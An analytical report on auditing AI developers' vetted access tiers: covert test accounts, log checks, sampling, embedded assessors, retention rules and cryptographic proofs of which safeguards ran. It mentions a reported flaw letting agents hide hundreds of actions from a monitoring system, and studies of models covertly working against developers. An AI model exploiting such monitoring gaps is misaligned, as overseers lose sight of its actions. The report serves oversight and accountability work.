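A few senior people at the developer could instead approve a cover organisation for the auditor and keep its name from the staff who run admission and enforcement. The auditor could then see how those staff treat an ordinary customer. This protects against an employee who adjusts the auditor's account, but not against the senior people who know the name.

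### Access arranged for official evaluators

Official evaluators often use access that the developer arranged for them. In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which safeguards would be running or whether they matched those for approved customers.

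Developers have good reason to give evaluators a special configuration. Measuring what a model can do requires turning the classifiers off, because a blocked request reveals little about the model's ability. But this test provides no evidence about the rules that actually apply to customers. A government institute may reasonably also test how well the safeguards work, which requires keeping the classifiers on with the settings customers get. That test provides evidence about customers' rules only if the institute's configuration matches theirs.

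Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Of their four assurance levels, only the highest lets an auditor rule out material deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. For now, evaluators could at least publish the account type, model, interface, settings and dates they used, and repeat some tests through a customer's account.

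### Tier members, donated records and logs

Genuine tier members make good testers because their history with the developer predates the audit. The auditor should choose them at random from the full list of approved customers, without telling the developer which ones it picked. The testers should send the prompts through their usual software. OpenAI's terms may forbid this testing, so OpenAI would have to give every customer permission in advance. It would then know that some customers were testing, but not which ones. Customers may still refuse to take part if they fear losing access for sending attack prompts.

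The auditor can compare these members' results with those from its own, openly registered account. If the same prompts produce different outcomes under the same settings, the discrepancy resembles the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road results. It would justify demanding an explanation but would not prove deceit, because the organisations' administrators might simply have enabled different options.

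An auditor can use donated records instead of new prompts. A customer provides copies of old requests and answers from before the developer knew that anyone would examine them. The auditor then resubmits the requests from its own account and compares the answers. Security firms may be reluctant to share records that could describe unpatched flaws in clients' systems. Customers who do donate may not be typical, and few will hand over evidence of their own misuse.

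Some answers will differ even without manipulation, because models vary and developers update them. Suppose an honest developer's decision to block or allow would change for 5% of resubmitted requests. Out of 200, the auditor would expect 10 mismatches, and 16 or more would be suspicious at the 5% significance level. If the developer persuaded the auditor that 10% was normal, that threshold would rise to 28, and a manipulation that produced 20 mismatches would pass unnoticed. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove more generally that a company that influences the estimate of ordinary error can hide its manipulation within it. The auditor should measure the variation independently, such as by having several tier members repeat the same requests.

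Internal logs could show directly which safeguards ran on each account, including the auditor's, but the developer produces those logs. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), which examines what auditors can detect at different levels of disclosure, assumes that companies avoid outright fabrication because the penalties are severe, but that they may describe a manipulation vaguely, for example as "post-processing". An exception for auditors could similarly be labeled in a settings file as a routine partner configuration, so the auditor would need to trace what each setting does and which accounts it affects.

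Donated records can help to check the logs. The developer would first hand over a fixed copy of its logs for the whole tier, and the auditor would then compare it with the customers' copies. If the developer had altered 5% of the entries at random, an auditor with 60 donated records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The chance would be lower if the developer had altered only the entries of customers who seemed unlikely to donate. The developer wouldn't have kept the requests and answers of customers with zero data retention, so those customers might have the only copies.

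## What can auditors check from inside the company, and what records do they need?

An auditor inside the company can look up who belongs to a tier and which safeguards ran on each request, instead of inferring both from the model's answers. In a control audit, the auditor checks whether a procedure is well designed and whether people and software followed it over a period, such as three months. How much the auditor can check depends on the records the developer keeps, and some customers' requests are not stored after the model answers them.

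### A control audit of Daybreak Red

An auditor examining Daybreak Red, OpenAI's higher vetted tier, over three months would begin with a complete list of the accounts that can get reduced safeguards. The list should come from the live system that assigns the safeguards, because the admissions team can list only the accounts it knows about. The list has to include employees, contractors, outside evaluators, cloud customers and partners' products as well as ordinary customers. A contractor was reportedly involved in the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview.

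The auditor should also use the request logs to list every account that got reduced safeguards at least once during the three months. If a faulty update makes the system treat a blank setting as permission, the affected accounts will appear in the logs even though they have no permission on file. The logs would also include an account that had access for a week and lost it before the audit began.

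Next, the auditor compares these accounts with OpenAI's approvals. In an invented example, 2,014 organisations have access in the live system, OpenAI has approved 2,006, and 1,998 appear in both records. Of the 16 without a matching approval, five have changed their names since OpenAI approved them, nine are test organisations that OpenAI set up, and two have no explanation, so the auditor would concentrate on those two. Eight approvals also have no match in the live system. Five are under the renamed organisations' old names, but the other three belong to organisations that have no access, and the system may be wrongly restricting them.

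A match shows only that someone approved the organisation. The auditor checks whether the approvals were sound by drawing a random sample of admission files and repeating each decision with the evidence the reviewer had at the time. The auditor, not OpenAI, should choose the files and should sample refusals separately.

To check enforcement, the auditor uses each request's user, organisation, project, model, product, setting and date to work out which safeguards the stated rules required, then compares them with the safeguards recorded in the log. Chloe, the bank employee in the earlier example, should get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the log shows reduced refusals on both, enforcement has failed on GPT-6.2 Astra.

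A log can be wrong even if no one has falsified it. The software that chooses the safeguards might record that it turned a classifier on, even though the classifier timed out and let the request through. Auditors can check for this by comparing the number of requests the model answered that needed screening with the number of decisions the classifier recorded. If the model answered a million such requests and the classifier recorded 999,200 decisions, 800 requests may have gone unscreened.

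The auditor then replays some requests in a test environment, using the model, classifier and settings recorded in the log. If the classifier blocks a request that the live system let through, OpenAI has to explain the difference. Replay requires the text of the request and the old version of the classifier, so OpenAI would have to keep both. As in a paired test, the auditor should send each request several times.

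Finally, the auditor reviews every change to the rules during the audit period, including changes to defaults, classifier thresholds and the models behind aliases. An auditor who looked only at the settings on the last day would miss a classifier that an engineer had turned off for a weekend. The list of changes should come from the history of the live software, since a list of approved changes would omit unapproved ones. For each change, the auditor checks who approved it, how OpenAI tested it, which accounts it affected and whether OpenAI updated its documentation.

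OpenAI already undergoes some similar outside checks. It lists a SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine a company's security controls, and certifications under ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for the management of AI. These are useful evidence that a company has working procedures. But a customer can't tell from these listings whether anyone checked a particular Daybreak member's admission or the classifier that ran on that member's requests.

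A control audit tests admission and enforcement most directly. It also helps check whether the stated rules are complete, because the auditor can look for undocumented settings in the live system. It is less effective at detecting other routes to the model. For example, a customer whose requests suddenly come from dozens of networks may be reselling access, but a careful reseller could avoid that pattern.

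### How many files to check

If 5% of a tier's admission decisions were wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen files would all be clean is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. An auditor who finds 59 clean files and no bad ones can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. For any error rate p, the number of clean files needed is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 299. One bad file changes the calculation:

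| Claim, at 95% confidence | Files needed if none is wrong | Files needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

An auditor who planned to check 59 files and found one error could claim only that the error rate is below about 7.8%. If the auditor replaced that file with another, the stated confidence level would no longer hold.

An error rate below 1% may still be too high for an access tier, because one criminal group could do a great deal of damage using a model with relaxed safeguards. In a tier of 2,000 members, the number of approved organisations and workspaces OpenAI counted in September, a rate below 1% could still mean 19 wrongly admitted members.

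If exactly one of the 2,000 organisations is an impostor, a random sample of n files includes it with probability n/2,000. A sample of 299 files has about a 15% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires 1,900 files. These figures assume that the auditor recognises the impostor's file as bad. If the forged papers would fool an auditor one time in five, checking all 2,000 files would give only an 80% chance of finding the impostor.

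Auditors can improve their chances of finding an impostor by first checking the files they consider riskiest, such as those of newly registered firms or applicants whose story changed after a refusal. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an even chance that the impostor is among the 200 riskiest files. Checking all 200, plus 99 chosen at random from the other 1,800, gives about a 53% chance of finding it, compared with 15% for a purely random sample of the same size. However, the auditor can say less about the rest of the tier, because 99 clean files support only the claim that the error rate among those 1,800 is below about 3%.

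Sampling is less useful for requests, because even a low error rate can affect many of them. If a tier handled ten million requests, an error rate just under 1% would mean almost 100,000 requests with the wrong safeguards. Errors may also cluster in one misconfigured project that a small sample misses. A program can check every log entry instead, because comparing logged settings with the stated rules is mechanical. The auditor can then spend more time on files and requests that need human judgement.

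### The four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels from AAL-1, where the auditor relies most on the company's word, to AAL-4, where the auditor relies on it least. The right-hand column below applies their scale to Daybreak Red.

| Level | How Brundage and colleagues describe it | What it could give for Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, mainly about a particular system | Tests of the Red models, plus OpenAI's own account of admission |
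| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Most of the control audit, with OpenAI identifying the relevant systems |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination; not yet feasible | Lists and logs that the auditor extracts independently, with continuous checks for changes |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception; not yet feasible | Evidence that the logs are genuine and that no hidden accounts or second set of rules exist |

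Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to begin at AAL-1 and the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. The difference is large for an access tier. At AAL-1, an auditor could report that a Red account worked as described, but would have to rely on OpenAI's claims about who holds the other accounts.

Developers already share some of the evidence an AAL-2 audit would need. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received written answers and internal documents, some of them unredacted, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). For a later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published account. Reviews like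 these can uncover mistakes, but they give little protection against a developer that deliberately withholds a document.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those change. A finding about Daybreak Red might lapse when OpenAI adds a model to the tier or changes how it handles a missing setting. Automated checks could detect such changes, and auditors could return less often to examine things that change more slowly, such as how reviewers make decisions.

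### The embedded-assessor programmes

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced programmes in which outside assessors work with internal systems and staff. OpenAI had tested such an arrangement from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system.

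OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. The pilot is good evidence that evaluators with inside access find faults outsiders would probably miss, but a control audit would need a second visit to check that the fixes worked.

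Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, though banks don't choose their inspectors.

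NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's assessors. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions that they may challenge in public. Only METR has the highest tier, which combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

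OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. The current assignments at both companies are narrower than the word "embedded" might suggest:

| Developer | Assessor | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
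| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Training runs, using analysis of models' internal workings |

Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

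OpenAI's assessors can receive some of the resources its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, saved versions of models, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with the staff responsible. Each assessor's access depends on its assignment. Apollo has a team of six for four months. Under its first assignment, which lasts six weeks, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

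### The dispute over staff and messages

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers said the November programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

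Under Apollo's terms, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would presumably hesitate. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. It also said that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

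Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

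In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that none of their assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also reports that three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI objected that the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise.

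The critics have the better argument about what Altman promised, since few employees work without the company's messaging system or need permission to speak to most colleagues. But the assignments are still useful, because Apollo can probably answer its questions about training and monitoring with much less than full employee access.

The limits on auditors' access to staff and messages would be a bigger problem for an audit of an access tier. If an engineer granted an urgent exception after a request on Slack, the formal record might show the new permission without the reason. Staff can also tell an auditor about systems the auditor didn't know to request. As a compromise, OpenAI could let auditors read the channels where staff discuss admission and safeguards, and speak privately to anyone who works on either.

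Even Anthropic's broader arrangement might not be enough for a full control audit, because METR can't see customer data and so can't replay customers' requests. METR could still review code and rule changes, and Anthropic could replace customers' names with codes so that METR could check whether approvals match access. But checking whether a testing firm should have been admitted requires its real name and documents, which Anthropic may also regard as customer data. An auditor would therefore need separate permission to check admissions, perhaps written into the terms that applicants accept.

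### What remains after a request

Auditors can check whether the right safeguards ran using only the developer's record of how it handled each request. That record can contain the account, approval, model, setting, classifier version and decision without including anything the user wrote. To replay a request or judge whether the classifier should have blocked it, auditors also need the request's text.

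By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days, and longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Eligible customers can get zero data retention, which keeps their requests and answers out of those logs. Some API features still store data for such customers. For example, the Conversations feature, which isn't eligible for zero data retention, stores conversations until someone deletes them. An auditor therefore has to check which features a customer used before assuming the text is gone.

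Zero data retention makes it harder to catch misuse spread across many requests. If the developer analyses each request alone and then discards it, it can miss an attacker who tries hundreds of variations of one prompt or divides a task among several accounts. Anthropic decided that zero retention was too dangerous for Mythos-class models, which include Mythos and Fable. Since 9 June, it has required 30-day retention for those models, including when customers reach them through another company's cloud.

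*Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags something harmful, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider, so an auditor may need the provider's cooperation.

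Thirty days of retention is short for a control audit. By the end of a three-month audit period, Anthropic would have deleted the ordinary requests from the first two months. It may keep flagged requests longer, but they are a misleading sample. An auditor can use them to help estimate how often the classifier raises false alarms, but not how often it wrongly allows requests, because those requests weren't flagged and are deleted with the ordinary ones.

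A developer could solve this by setting aside a few randomly chosen requests each day. Four a day for three months would give about 360, more than the 299 needed to support a claim that the error rate is below 1% if all are correct. Customers would have to agree in advance, and the auditor would need a secure place to read the requests. There is some precedent for this, since OpenAI already reserves the right to retain a sample of requests for automated safety review in one of its privacy arrangements.

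### Monitoring that keeps the text from the developer

Both companies have since developed ways to monitor related requests without letting their staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach, previewed in August, with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic later adopted a similar idea, so auditors can learn more by comparing who receives the warnings.

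In OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, the customer can keep its requests and answers on its own infrastructure, where automated software looks for patterns across them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem, and can use this to restrict the customer without seeing the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

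An auditor at OpenAI could check whether each signal led to a decision and whether OpenAI treated similar signals alike. To judge whether a signal was correct, the auditor would need the customer's copy. A customer that wants to appeal has a reason to provide it, but a customer could also withhold it to hide misuse.

OpenAI can also require some customers to accept other retention arrangements for particular models. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted text on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Letting an outside auditor read the text could break that promise, because that is also human review. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read requests that classifiers flag.

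Anthropic's system gives the customer more responsibility. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says a customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic's employees don't have to review the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team therefore has to handle the alerts.

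Having the customer review flags should work well against someone who has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer itself is reselling access or attacking someone, since the people who review the flags may be involved. An auditor would need to know whether Anthropic also receives some signal and what happens if the customer ignores an alert.

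Anthropic planned to introduce these safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their internal business applications. Real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to requests from those applications.

The main arrangements leave an auditor with the following evidence:

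| Arrangement | Who holds the requests and answers | What an auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default API logs | OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | Recent text and classifier results |
| Zero data retention at either company | Only the customer, if it keeps copies | Handling records at the developer, and any text the customer donates |
| Private Safety Processing with customer storage | The customer | OpenAI's signals and decisions, and text with the customer's consent |
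| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Results of automated review, but not ordinarily the text |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Recent text, older flagged text and the log of human access, if Anthropic permits it |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | The customer | The customer's logs, flags and responses, with its consent |

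None of these arrangements prevents the developer from storing handling records. Both companies could therefore give an auditor a complete account of which safeguards ran, if they record it and keep it for the whole audit period. Classifier results are a borderline case because OpenAI describes them as metadata derived from customers' content, so an auditor should establish beforehand whether OpenAI keeps them under zero data retention.

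For text that only customers hold, the auditor could ask a random selection of customers to run the replay on their own systems and return only the results. This protects their secrets, but the auditor then has to trust the customers' software as well as the developer's records. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges for such arrangements.

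### The risk of letting auditors in

An audit creates new copies of sensitive information and gives more people access to powerful models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, group the security risks into seven categories:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards;
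- accidental exposure of information;
- stolen credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The researchers drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google funded the project. They rate each risk separately for six kinds of access, from sending queries to handling the model's internals. Auditors checking a tier's controls don't normally need the model's weights, so they can avoid the kind of access that would make the model easiest to steal.

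An audit's records are valuable to an attacker. A complete list of Daybreak Red users identifies the people whose logins are worth stealing. Their admission files may contain identity documents and reports on clients' weaknesses, and requests that a classifier missed give an attacker examples to imitate. If the auditor replays requests on a less restricted model, the auditor's account also gives access to that model, so it belongs on the list of users that the audit checks.

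Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security principles, including giving people only the access they need for a limited time and planning for someone to break in. For a tier audit, the developer could remove names from the request logs, let only a few auditors read admission files, and run replays in a closed environment. The auditor's permissions should expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

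The auditor's own computers need protection too. METR (2026) allows logins only with FIDO2, a standard used by hardware security keys, and restricts most services to approved devices. Its researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to use. In the summer pilot, OpenAI went further by escorting the two researchers and keeping their company-issued devices on its premises.

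Companies also worry that assessors may take trade secrets to rivals. Keeping every device on site reduces that risk, but it can leave the audited company in control of the auditor's notes and evidence. If OpenAI later disputed a finding, the auditor might be unable to produce the records behind it. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy, under terms that let the auditor open it in a dispute.

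## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove which rules were applied?

An organisation can prove that it applied one rule to everyone without publishing the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for computerised decisions such as choosing tax returns to audit or running the US visa lottery. Kroll and colleagues wanted people to know that a decision had "procedural regularity", meaning that everyone had gone through the same procedure and nobody had designed it to disadvantage a particular person.

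Publishing the software wouldn't prove which rules were applied, because readers can't tell whether it produced a particular decision. The organisation's logs don't prove this either, since they are ordinary files that someone can rewrite. Access tiers have the same problem, and developers also have good reasons to keep their classifiers and customer lists secret.

### Commitments and append-only logs

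A commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, which the owner publishes while keeping the file secret. One way to make it is to combine the file with a long random number, r, and put both through a hash function, H, which turns any input into a string of fixed length:

commitment = H(file, r)

In practice, nobody can recover the file from the commitment or find a different file that produces the same commitment. If the owner later reveals the file and r, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the commitment.

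The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. If OpenAI published only H("Red") for a customer's Daybreak approval, anyone could hash the three possible values and see which one matched.

Kroll and colleagues say a cryptographic commitment is like a document in a sealed envelope. The owner can't change the document afterwards, but may have sealed nonsense or may refuse to open the envelope. A court could punish the refusal without learning what the rule was.

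The date of a commitment matters too, because a developer could write a rule after a complaint and claim to have had it all along. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. For rules that change often, an append-only log is more practical. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of everything before it, so altering an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. The developer could still show different logs to different people, so auditors and customers need to check that they were given the same latest fingerprint. If Anthropic had logged its system cards this way, an auditor could have confirmed that a saved copy of Fable's card was the one in force on 9 June.

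*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes keeping such commitments on a blockchain, a log that many computers maintain together. Its design prevents back-dating and lets the public check secret records against secret rules. It also makes deletions accountable, which would be useful when a developer promises to discard customers' requests.

### A receipt for each answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In the scheme Kroll and colleagues describe, an organisation commits to its policy, the inputs to a decision and the outcome. It then proves that applying the policy to those inputs gives that outcome. Anyone can check the proof, but they learn nothing else about the policy or the person.

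Suppose a developer with 2,000 approved organisations uses this scheme for its tiers. It puts two commitments in a public log, one to its table of tiers and safeguards and the other to its list of approved organisations.

The developer uses a Merkle tree for the list. It hashes each organisation's entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one fingerprint, called the root, remains. To show that an entry belongs to the list, the developer needs one extra hash for each level of the tree. A list of 2,000 needs 11 levels, since 2¹¹ is 2,048, so with 32-byte hashes the evidence takes up 352 bytes.

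Chloe, the bank employee from the earlier example, now sends a request to GPT-6 Astra. Her answer comes with a receipt that contains:

- the date and the name of the model;
- references to the log entries for the table and the customer list;
- commitments to the request and the answer;
- a commitment to her employer's name, its approval, and her own access and settings;
- a commitment to the safeguards used;
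- a zero-knowledge proof and the developer's signature.

An auditor checks the signature, confirms that the log entries are older than the request, and runs a public program to check the proof. A valid proof shows that the hidden employer is on the committed list, that the table prescribes the hidden safeguards for Chloe's access, and that those safeguards ran on the request and allowed the answer. The auditor doesn't see the name of the bank or any other customer. If Chloe wants to confirm that the receipt is hers, the developer can give her the random numbers she needs to open the commitments to her request and answer.

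The developer can prove that a member of the public such as Ana got standard safeguards without having to prove that she isn't on the list, because anyone may have those safeguards. A vetted user who wrongly received a receipt for standard safeguards would have a reason to complain.

The same method could help with the concern that auditors see different rules than other users do. Kroll and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof can show which inputs a policy uses, so the developer could prove that its table never uses an account's name. But some developers adjust safeguards for accounts they consider risky. If the table includes a risk flag, an employee could flag the auditor's account to change which rules apply to it, and every receipt would still be valid.

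*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they do, prove that their actions are consistent, and calculate totals together without pooling their records. AI developers and the cloud companies that host their models could similarly publish how many requests received reduced safeguards each month.

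### What it costs to prove that a model ran

Proving that Chloe's employer is on the list and that the developer used the right row of the table should take little computation, because it requires only a few hashes and a lookup. Proving that a classifier ran is much harder, since a classifier may be a neural network that performs billions of calculations. The developer could avoid that work by signing a statement that the classifier ran, but Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating it is supposed to detect.

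Until recently, the full proof was impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites estimates that zkLLM, an earlier proving system, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. (A token is a word or part of a word.) *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a much faster system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The figures below come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they show only the rough scale.

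| System | What it proved | Proving time | Keeps weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as reported in *DiFR* | One pass through Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds, after 986 seconds to commit to the weights | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, as reported by Solberg | 1,024-token passages on Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |
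| FlashProve-Next, by Song | Random checks of a response from Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | Yes |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single graphics processor. Proofs take much longer on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for 16 tokens took 104 seconds with the smallest version of GPT-2 tested and 526 seconds with the largest.

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents, and producing it takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg calculates that a developer with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve avoids this leak, but by default it checks only one token after each passage rather than a whole reply.

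Another problem is that a model's ordinary arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. Rounding can change with the hardware or with the other requests processed at the same time, and a small change can alter every later word. Sable and FlashProve therefore use a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original about 86% of the time. A developer would have to use the whole-number version for its customers, because the proof wouldn't cover the original. A borderline request might pass one version of a classifier and fail the other.

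Song tries to avoid this by recording the normal computation and proving random parts of it, allowing for rounding. The method can also cover hidden instructions to the model, which would help an auditor check any rules the developer puts there. But by default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to 10% increases the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6. A small classifier could fit within the tolerated share, so a developer would need to prove it separately. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version but says a developer could cover one by committing to it as a separate model.

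Other researchers accept weaker evidence to save more time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to every step of the computation, then reveals a few selected paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on Llama-2-7B. Because the auditor sees only those paths, they can miss an error elsewhere.

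Cryptography can also help prove how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could support a claim about how the developer trained a specialised model for an access tier, but it wouldn't show who had used the model.

### Proving only the receipts an auditor picks

A developer could attach only the commitments to each answer and produce the full zero-knowledge proof, which takes a lot of computation, when an auditor asks for it. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to audits on demand.

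At Sable's speed and price, proving ten million requests would cost $640,000 and take one processor about 29 years. Proving 299 randomly chosen receipts would cost about $19 and take under eight hours. If none of them is wrong, that sample is enough to support a claimed error rate below 1%. Proofs for a real tier would cost more if its models were larger or the proofs had to hide the weights.

Neither side should control which receipts the auditor checks. Following a method that Kroll and colleagues describe for lotteries, the developer would first commit to a random number. The auditor would then choose another, and a public program would combine the two to pick the receipts. The developer would have to fix the complete set of receipts beforehand.

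To produce the proof, the developer also needs the original request. Under zero data retention, the customer would have to supply it, and the commitment in the receipt would show whether the customer had changed it.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware is usually much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the company that made it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator isn't supposed to read or change. When a program starts there, the hardware calculates a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement to produce an attestation. A user checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

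An old attestation could come from a program that no longer runs, so the user can send a new random number each time and require the hardware to include it in the attestation. But *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that an attestation identifies a program without showing that it is harmless. The hardware will attest to code that contains an exception for auditors, so someone still has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program.

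Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to test a model when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions. Both parties send encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the test and publishes the result in a log, along with fingerprints of the model and the test. Later, a user can get an attestation that an answer came from the tested model. For access tiers, the attested program would also have to include the safeguards, or the user would learn only which model had answered.

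Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 prompts for each of three tests. Inside the enclave, the model produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A graphics processor without an enclave produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, making the enclave about 48 times as expensive. Most of the difference came from running the model on an ordinary processor. The researchers expect that suitable graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

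### Proof that a guardrail ran

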